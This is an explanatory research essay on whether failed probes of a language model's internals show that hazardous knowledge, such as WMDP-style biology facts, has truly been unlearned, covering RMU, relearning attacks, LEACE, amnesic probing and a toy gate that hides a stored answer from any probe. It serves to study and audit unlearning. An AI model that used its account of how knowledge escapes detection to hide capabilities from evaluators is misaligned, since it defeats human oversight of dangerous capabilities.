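# Whether undetectable internal knowledge means a dangerous capability is absent

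## What is being inferred when a search finds nothing

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. That training teaches it grammar, facts and skills, including some its developer would rather it lacked, such as knowledge of what makes a virus spread more easily. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also try to remove the knowledge through further training or editing, which is called unlearning, but then they need to check whether it worked. Models that never went through unlearning also need checking, because they may have dangerous capabilities that ordinary questions have not brought out. In both cases, researchers can search the model's internals. When they find nothing, as sometimes happens, the knowledge may be absent, or it may be present in a form the search can't detect.

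### Weights, activations and kinds of knowing

A model's weights are its stored numbers, usually billions of them, which stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input. Each layer of the model turns the previous layer's activations into new ones, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Everything the model has learned is in the weights, but the activations reflect only the part used for that input. A researcher who inspects activations therefore sees only a sample of what the model has learned.

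Here, knowledge means a stored fact. A capability is what a model can do under the best elicitation, meaning the most that anyone can get out of it by prompting, changing its activations or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A propensity is what the model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws a similar distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. A model that refuses every question about virology has a low propensity to answer, but its capability may be unaffected. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists confusing the two among the common faults of existing evaluations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. Tests record only performance, so evaluators always have to infer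 competence from it.

Definitions of capability differ on whether a capability that appears only after fine-tuning was already present. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Suppose a model fails every question until someone fine-tunes it briefly on examples that contain none of the answers. The capability was absent on a strict reading of that definition, but present all along under the best-elicitation standard. The second standard is better for safety because an attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune them, but it requires researchers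 to distinguish training that reveals knowledge from training that teaches it.

Knowledge is hidden if it is still in the weights but the model does not express it, and removed if the weights no longer carry it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) draws a similar line between suppression and removal and warns that the two have very different consequences. An exact definition of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer, and with it the training data, had been the other year. If unlearning had removed the fact, the final weights would not be predictably different. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning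 procedure. Removal then means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Computing this directly would mean training the model again and again on altered histories, so researchers rely on tests that approximate it. The approach also suits facts better than skills. As Deeb and Roger acknowledge, their test cannot cover something like the ability to write code, which nobody can easily split into independent pieces.

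### The argument in three lines

The step from an empty search to a safe model runs as follows:

1. The search found nothing.
2. It would have found the capability had it been there.
3. So the capability is absent.

The third line follows from the first two. The first only reports what happened, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which is a claim about the search rather than the model. Repeating the same search on the same model cannot support that claim. Researchers have to test the search on models whose contents they know by other means.

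Some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the capability is there, and let s be the chance that the search finds a capability that is there. If the search never raises a false alarm, then the probability that the capability is there despite an empty result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

With p at 0.9 and s at 0.5, this comes to 0.82, so the search has barely lowered the probability. With s at 0.95, it is still 0.31. These figures are invented, but a high p is a fair starting point for an unlearned model, because the original model had the knowledge and the only doubt is whether unlearning removed it.

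The conclusion can also go beyond what the search looked for, because many searches look for facts while the third line is about a capability. A model can know the relevant facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into the steps of making a weapon, as *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes about its own test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse in models trained on filtered data, which lacked the facts but used them well once they were pasted into the prompt.

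### Four tests

Probing takes the fewest resources of the search methods. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the right answer to a question, from a model's activations. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer, W and b are numbers fitted to examples, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction ŷ. The researcher needs access to the activations and labelled examples, which for hazardous knowledge means hazardous questions with their answers. Probing does not change the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. They list concluding "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing. Deeb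 and Roger think linear probes may recover what is in the activations but are too weak to detect what is in the weights.

Amnesic probing starts from a probe that has succeeded. The researcher erases the property from the activations and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. For a yes-or-no property that the probe finds along a direction w, the erasing step is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of the activations that lies along w. The model then carries on from h̃. If its answers get worse, the erased information was contributing to them. This test too works on activations. It needs labels, a way to alter activations in mid-computation, and a task on which to measure the damage. Since it assumes a property that a probe can already decode, it cannot rescue a search in which the probe came up empty.

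Relearning tests change a model's weights instead of reading its activations. The researcher fine-tunes an unlearned model, usually on the kind of material it was meant to lose, and records how much of the lost knowledge returns and how fast. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, do this at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and keep the result that is worst for the defender. They compare it with a never-exposed model, trained from scratch without the knowledge, which they call an oracle. Relearning requires the right to change the weights and a supply of hazardous text, which doesn't have to be labelled. It also requires far more computing than a probe. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model of 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens, and each such attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips.

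Fine-tuning elicitation changes a model's weights to try to shift its propensity without supplying the answers. It applies to any model, including one suspected of withholding a capability. Deeb and Roger designed a version for unlearned models. They split a set of facts into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other, then train the model on the first (628 questions) and test it on the second (157). If accuracy on the second group recovers, as it largely did for facts the models had learned in their original training, the answers must already have been in the weights. The test requires labelled questions, access to the weights and repeated runs at different settings. A failure to recover accuracy is harder to interpret than a recovery because, as Deeb and Roger concede, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might defeat the test.

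### How developers make a model unlearn

Unlearning usually starts from two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. Training then minimises a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as the developer wants. The loss has one term for each set. In the table, a_old and a_new are the activations of the original and altered models, and α, c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the terms.

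| Method | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −L_forget + α·L_retain |
| Maximum entropy | L_uniform + L_retain |
| RMU | ‖a_new − c·u‖² on the forget set + α·‖a_new − a_old‖² on the retain set |
| Circuit breaking | c₁·ReLU(cos(a_old, a_new)) on the forget set + c₂·‖a_new − a_old‖ on the retain set |

Gradient difference and maximum entropy act on the model's outputs. L_forget and L_retain are cross-entropy losses, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, so the minus sign in gradient difference rewards bad predictions on the forget set. Maximum entropy aims for uninformative outputs, and its first term is lowest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability.

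Li and colleagues' method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction u, scaled up by a number c. Their experiments suggest that it works because the resulting activations are so large that later layers have trouble processing them. The training changes weights in only three layers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea behind RMU into circuit breaking, which is meant to stop a model from producing harmful output under attack. The cosine in the circuit-breaking loss is 1 when old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss stops pushing the activations apart once they reach a right angle. During training, the coefficient c₁ falls by half while c₂ rises from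 zero to the same value.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim of circuit breaking as scrambling the processing of harmful text until no linearly encoded information about it is left. When a linear probe finds nothing after RMU or circuit breaking, this is weak evidence about the weights as a whole, because the training targeted the information the probe uses. Li and colleagues wrote that because their own method alters three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

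### WMDP, the usual stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers cannot publish the most dangerous facts to test whether models have lost them, so they commonly use a substitute, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, either because it comes before it or because it is a component of it, and removed anything experts flagged as sensitive. RMU, an unlearning method, cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its score on the virology part fell from 52.4% to 25.9% because the method had also removed introductory virology.

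A score above 25%, which is chance on a four-choice question, does not necessarily show knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model that favors long answers could score in the forties without any knowledge of biology. The shortcut also complicates low scores. The unlearned Zephyr-7B scores 31%, worse than always choosing the longest answer, which suggests that unlearning disturbed how the model handles these questions in addition to whatever it did to the model's knowledge. To limit the problem, O'Brien and colleagues built two harder subsets. One keeps the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer choices alone, which discards almost a third of the biology part. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare them.

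Even a cleaner WMDP score would measure only factual knowledge, not whether a model can plan laboratory work, interpret images or operate software tools. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on such abilities. Some evidence suggests that WMDP scores also reflect knowledge of more dangerous facts than those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. However, they tested this on only one model, and the withheld questions came from the same multiple-choice set, so they may be answerable by the same shortcuts.

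Li and colleagues also used WMDP to draw the three-line inference. They trained linear probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of models treated with RMU. The probes' accuracy was only slightly above chance, which they took to suggest that RMU does more than mask or hide the information. Their second premise is that a linear classifier trained on half of a benchmark would find the answers if the weights still held them. A result in their appendix gives reason to doubt this. Fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the score, although that training may have retaught some of the material.

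## What a failed probe can prove in theory

Li and colleagues' probes read activations, while Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of weights. By information theory, a successful probe can show that an answer is in the weights, but failure can't show that the answer is absent, however many inputs the researcher tries.

### The founding year as one bit

Mutual information, which must be zero for an answer Y to count as removed, is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

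I(U(θ), Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ))

H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain an analyst is about the answer before seeing the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) measures how uncertain they are afterwards. In the World Health Organization example, an analyst who considers 1948 and 1949 equally likely starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the weights reveal the year, no uncertainty is left and the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose instead that unlearning partly worked, so that even the best analysis of the weights leaves the analyst 75% sure of the year. The remaining uncertainty is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits, so about 0.19 bits of information about the year are still in the weights. The mutual information is zero only if even the best analysis leaves the two years equally likely.

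Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data end up with different weights, and a difference in weights proves nothing by itself. For the founding year to count as removed, the possible final weights and their probabilities must be the same for both years. A real model has only one history, in which the year was 1948, so it is awkward to measure how much the weights depend on the year. In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, a study of removing training data from image classifiers, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) remark that such a quantity is difficult even to define when the data are fixed.

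An article about the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 also reveals its founding year, so a developer who unlearns the encyclopedia entry but keeps the article has not removed that information. This is why Deeb and Roger want facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data.

### Why the bound has only one side

A model computes its activations from its weights, and a probe computes its prediction from the activations. This gives a chain:

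Y → θ → U(θ) → activations → prediction

If the researcher fixes the inputs without using Y, each step depends only on the one before it, plus randomness that has nothing to do with Y. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then applies: processing can lose information about Y but cannot add any. So

I(prediction, Y) ≤ I(activations, Y) ≤ I(U(θ), Y)

Golatkar and colleagues use the same chain to limit what an attacker can learn from a network's final activations. The inequality also implies that a certificate of removal would need an upper limit on the information in the weights, which, as *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) points out, limits everything an attacker could extract. Golatkar and colleagues derive such limits by adding random noise to the weights and treating the network as roughly linear in them, which is reasonable when fine-tuning has barely moved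 the weights. Facts that a language model learned throughout its original training are a much harder case.

Probes supply lower limits instead. For a yes-or-no answer with both values equally common, a probe with error rate e on new examples shows that the activations carry at least

1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% proves at least 0.53 bits of information, while an error rate of 50% proves only at least zero bits, which is true of any model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, argue in the same way from Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information. The version they print is too loose to give a useful bound for a yes-or-no label, but the binary version above supports their point.

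A successful probe can be informative even when the model's own answers are wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked the correct answer 74% of the time when the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) applies this to unlearning, where a developer can make the last stage of a model insensitive to an answer, so that the outputs reveal almost nothing while the hidden layers still carry it.

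*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves the asymmetry without using probabilities. Two internal states must differ if a probe gives different results for them, but they may also differ if it gives the same result. A probe can prove absence only if it preserves all the information in the representation it reads, and a probe that reduces thousands of activations to one of four answers discards nearly all of it. Even a lossless probe could prove absence only from the activations, because the second inequality in the chain allows the weights to contain more information.

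### Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that does. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average value of −log f(y | x) that any predictor f in the family can achieve, where f(y | x) is the probability it gives the true answer y after seeing x. The V-information is then

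I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. A linear probe estimates V-information for the linear family.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so they have high mutual information with the enemy's plans. An ordinary reader can't use them, so their V-information is close to zero. Decrypting the messages raises their V-information. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information.

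This matters for probing because a model's layers also compute. A linear probe may fail at the tenth layer and succeed at the twentieth if the layers between decode the information. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, argue that a model can use a property only if the property is extractable from its activations, and they measure extractability with a linear probe. The argument holds for mutual information but not for what a linear probe can extract, since the model's remaining layers are not linear. *LEACE* (2023) includes the missing condition that a family of classifiers' failure to extract a property rules out the model's use of it only if the family is expressive enough relative to the model.

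Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, because information that no attacker could reach would do no harm. But it is hard to establish that no attacker can reach it. Cryptography shows how badly inspection can fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can build into some networks hidden behaviour that no efficient algorithm can detect, even from the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs backdoors that stay undetectable even if the detector has unlimited computing power.

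When a linear probe fails, an obvious next step is to try a more powerful one. As long as a family of probes includes all constant guesses, enlarging it never lowers the V-information, and with no restriction on the family, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information. Larger probes sometimes succeed where linear ones struggle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes in several languages.

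But larger probes need more examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating V-information. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, and it grows with the complexity of the family of probes. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies probes for social bias, traces failures to weak signals, too few examples and curved arrangements of the data. With the number of examples typical of an audit, its nonlinear probes did worse than its linear ones on real activations. So when a large probe also fails, the dataset may be too small.

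### What linear erasure leaves behind

Researchers can make a linear probe fail on purpose with erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE, which edit activations until no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor beats a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every class. A linear predictor's average output on a class equals its output at the class's average activation. The usual loss functions are convex, so spreading predictions around their average cannot lower the average loss. When all classes have the same average activation, always guessing the predictor's output at that point therefore does at least as well as using the predictor.

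The guarantee covers only the class averages, so the classes may differ in any other way. It is also exact only on the data used to fit the eraser, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that it does not automatically extend to new data.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, each independently equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is their product.

| a | b | Label (a times b) | a + b | Size of a + b, minus 1 |
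|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The points with label 1 average to (0, 0), and so do the points with label −1, so a linear probe trained with the usual cross-entropy loss ends up with weights of zero. It gives both labels a probability of one half and scores 50%. The last column matches the label in every row, and a network with two hidden units can compute it as ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1, so a small nonlinear probe scores 100%. The activations therefore contain one full bit of information about the label that linear probes can't use at all.

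The 50% depends on training the probe to minimise its loss. Someone who drew the boundary by hand, predicting 1 only when a and b are both 1, would get three of the four rows right. Conversely, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a probe with perfect accuracy whose loss is almost as bad as a coin toss, because it always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half. Researchers who report that a probe found nothing should therefore say whether they mean loss or accuracy.

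Ravfogel and colleagues use the same four-point arrangement to show that the last layer of a language model could recover linearly erased information. Earlier work had assumed it could not, because that layer turns activations into scores linearly. But choosing among several outputs is not linear. A classifier with four outputs can identify which row of the table applies, and the row determines the label. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies, after linearly erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Classifiers with four to eight outputs recovered gender almost perfectly. They had trained these classifiers to reveal gender, so the result shows what a model's output layer could do, and an ordinary output layer might reveal much less.

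### An answer behind a closed gate

In the product example, a better probe solves the problem. No probe of the activations can solve the next one.

Let q be 1 when the input asks when the World Health Organization was founded, and 0 otherwise. The network computes a gate, g = ReLU(q − t), with the threshold t set to 2. One weight, v, stores the answer as 1 for 1948 or −1 for 1949. The network passes the product g·v to the next layer. Since q never exceeds 1, the gate and the product are 0 on every input, and all the activations are the same whichever year v stores. Although the weights hold the full bit, a probe of any size, trained on the activations from any number of inputs, can't guess the year with better than 50% accuracy.

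If someone lowers t from 2 to 0.5, g becomes 0.5 on the founding question, and the next layer receives 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the year. This changes only one weight, and the person changing it doesn't have to know the answer, so the answer must have been in the weights already.

Real networks could also hold knowledge that a probe misses. Golatkar and colleagues note that many different settings of a deep network's weights produce the same activations on all test samples, and that an attacker might exploit which of these settings the network has to recover forgotten data. They also warn that a crafted input may extract a lot of information even from a network whose activations closely match those of a network trained without the data. A researcher who probes a network only on ordinary questions could therefore miss knowledge that becomes active only on an unusual prompt.

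The example shows that such hiding is possible, but not that fine-tuning will always undo it. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. With this gate fully shut, small changes in t or v have no effect, so training would leave both unchanged. The gate would open only if training increased q for some other reason. Fine-tuning can therefore miss stored information too. A gate that is only nearly shut lets through a trace of the answer, which training can amplify and a sensitive enough probe might detect.

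### When a successful probe misleads

The one-sided bound assumes that the probe gets its information about Y only from the activations. But researchers train probes on labelled answers, so a probe can learn the task from the labels and use the activations only as a record of the input.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well probes can memorise a task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

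| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about the same on the real task. The large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. A larger probe can find a nonlinear code that a linear one missed, but its extra power also helps it memorise labels. Barez and colleagues advise caution when only the nonlinear probe succeeds.

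Controls work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning recover the right answer when transplanted. States from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes reported in the main text did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Selectivity can also mislead. The prompt-based probe introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

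### Probing for a single fact

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that reads only the World Health Organization's founding year from a model's activations. Every training example has the label 1948, so the probe learns to output 1948 whatever the activations contain. Rewording the question doesn't change the label, and examples with a different label could come only from models retrained on altered histories, which is impractical.

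In practice, researchers pool many questions and train the probe to predict something that varies among them, such as which of four choices is correct. Independent facts help because the training answers then give no clue to the test answers, so the probe cannot score well from the labels alone. But independence also leaves the probe very little to generalise from. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a probe can only guess on a word that never appeared in training. With independent facts, the probe can succeed only if the model marks correct answers in a similar way across questions. If the model stored each date in its own form, or retrieved it only when about to write it down, the probe would fail even though the model contained the knowledge.

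Facts that form a pattern, such as which countries share a border, are easier to probe than facts that don't, such as the years organizations were founded. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trains probes to classify country borders and compares them with probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. Countries' locations determine many borders at once, so a probe that can read locations could classify pairs it has never seen.

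Goel and colleagues instead use a probe that predicts whether a text belonged to the forget set. This label varies from text to text and requires no answers. However, identifying a forget-set text doesn't show that the model knows what it says. After RMU, for instance, a probe might identify the text by the unusual size of its activations, even if the model had lost every fact in it.

Pooling questions into one average score also hides small remnants of knowledge. Half of WMDP's biology part is about 636 questions. If a probe could read the answers to 25 of them and guessed the rest, it would score about 28% on average. Chance alone produces scores from roughly 22% to 28% on that many questions, so the researcher would probably report that the probe found nothing.

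## Erasing information from activations to see whether it is used

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry a property, but the model may not use it. Amnesic probing checks whether it does by erasing the property from the activations while the model runs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to study what language models do with grammar. They also claimed that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information, which, if true, would matter a great deal for hazardous knowledge.

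### Three ways to erase a property

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled inputs, record the activations at one layer and train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Run the model again, make the same edit at that layer and let the later layers carry on from the edited activations.
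5. Compare the model's outputs with and without the edit.

Steps 2 and 3 make up iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. If the rows of a matrix W are the probe's directions, the projection is

P = I − W⁺W

where I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. For a single direction, this is the erasing step given earlier for a yes-or-no property. Since W(Ph) = 0 for any activations h, the probe now gives the same output for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so researchers train further probes and combine the projections:

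h̃ = P_m ⋯ P₂P₁h

INLP makes each probe it has trained useless, but it doesn't guarantee that the next linear probe, or a nonlinear one, will fail. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to erase gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, while a different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so someone who had tried only the latter would have missed the remaining information.

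Mean projection needs no trained probe. For a property with two values, it computes the average activations for each value, μ₁ and μ₀, and applies a projection P that removes the direction w = μ₁ − μ₀. The two averages are then equal, because P(μ₁ − μ₀) = Pw = 0. Equal averages are the condition for defeating every linear probe. For a property with more values, the method removes one direction per value, which is the difference between the average for that value and the average for the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

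LEACE gives the same guarantee with the smallest edit that any linear eraser can make, measured by the average squared change in the activations. Its formula is

r(h) = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix A rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. The savings can be large. In an experiment on BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions per token, *LEACE* reports that the method erased parts of speech by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still beat the baseline.

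### Probe accuracy and use in BERT

BERT learned by filling in hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues measured its word predictions. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from the last of the model's 12 layers. In their first experiment, BERT could see every word and only had to reproduce it, which it did correctly 94% of the time.

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasing | After erasing random directions |
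|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily read where phrases start and end, yet erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model can contain information it does not use. However, accuracy did fall when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase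 boundaries from the middle layers, so BERT may use the information in earlier layers and merely retain it in the final one.

BERT's errors suggest that erasing part-of-speech information removed roughly what it was meant to. When the target word was hidden, the erasure cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one of them nearly identifies it. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final".

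### Separating use from collateral damage

Any large edit to the activations is likely to harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. First, they removed the same number of random directions. If this harms the model as much as erasing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. Second, they restored the erased information by attaching the correct label to the edited activations and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

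In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties and applied both controls to all three erasure methods. The table shows word accuracy after erasing each property, with the result for random directions in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
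|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less harm than random erasure, so it gave no evidence that the model uses them. It had made 779 and 765 projections in a 768-dimensional space, which left little of the activations intact. Mean projection and LEACE passed the control every time, and their estimates of the harm were much smaller. Erasing grammatical role reduced performance by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original study, which suggests that most of the original damage came from removing other information.

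Adding the labels back brought accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical role and 92% for fine parts of speech. Full recovery would be 97% or 98%, higher than the original 94%, because the labels themselves help to identify the word. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to unedited activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

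Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only a single run, but the gaps between methods are too large for that to matter much. INLP's own results are less stable. Fine-grained parts of speech passed the random control in 2020, when INLP removed 585 directions, but failed it in the repeat, when INLP ran for longer. The choice of method can also change the layer where a property seems to matter most. In the *LEACE* experiment on parts of speech, INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

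In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured two ways an edit can fail, by changing the target property too little or changing everything else too much. They edited BERT's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural, then checked each edit with separately trained probes. No method was reliable at every layer, and the two erasure methods they tested, including INLP, did worse than methods that switch a property to its other value. They did not test mean projection or LEACE. Because they used probes to judge whether an edit was complete, their scores cannot account for information those probes miss.

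### Whether a model can use what a probe cannot predict

Elazar and colleagues treat a successful probe as a precondition for their method. If a probe scores at chance, they write, "the information cannot be used by the model, to begin with". This is true if no function can predict the property from everything that one layer passes on, because by the data-processing inequality the later layers cannot use it either. But a real probe can learn only a limited family of functions, and it reads particular activations on particular inputs, so a chance score does not show that this condition holds.

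Their own experiments show how much the family of probes matters. They erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with all words visible, until a linear probe at that layer scored close to the baseline. If the claim held for linear probes, later layers could not have used the information, but new probes on those layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, so later layers can recompute the label if the identity survives in some form. They may also have used the special markers that BERT adds to each sentence, which the researchers left unedited. Erasing from the upper layers, which leaves fewer layers to recompute the label, lowered later probes' scores by 17 to 46 points.

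A probe can also be applied at the wrong position. Lasri and colleagues studied how BERT chooses between singular and plural forms of a hidden verb. Every hidden word enters the model as the same vector, so a probe at that position finds no information about number before the first layer. BERT gets the number from the subject, mostly by way of other words in the sentence, and uses it to choose the verb form. Erasing number impaired this choice only up to layer 8 at the subject, and only in the last few layers at the verb. Directions fitted to verbs did no damage when erased from nouns, so erasing at the right position can still fail if the directions were fitted to a different kind of word.

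A failed probe describes an average over a dataset, so the choice of inputs matters. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe may fail to read gender across a whole set of biographies but succeed among the nurses alone. This can happen if the direction that marks women among nurses marks men in another profession, so that the averages cancel. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes protection over a whole dataset from protection within each group. An auditor who mixes many kinds of hazardous question in one dataset could miss the model's knowledge for the same reason.

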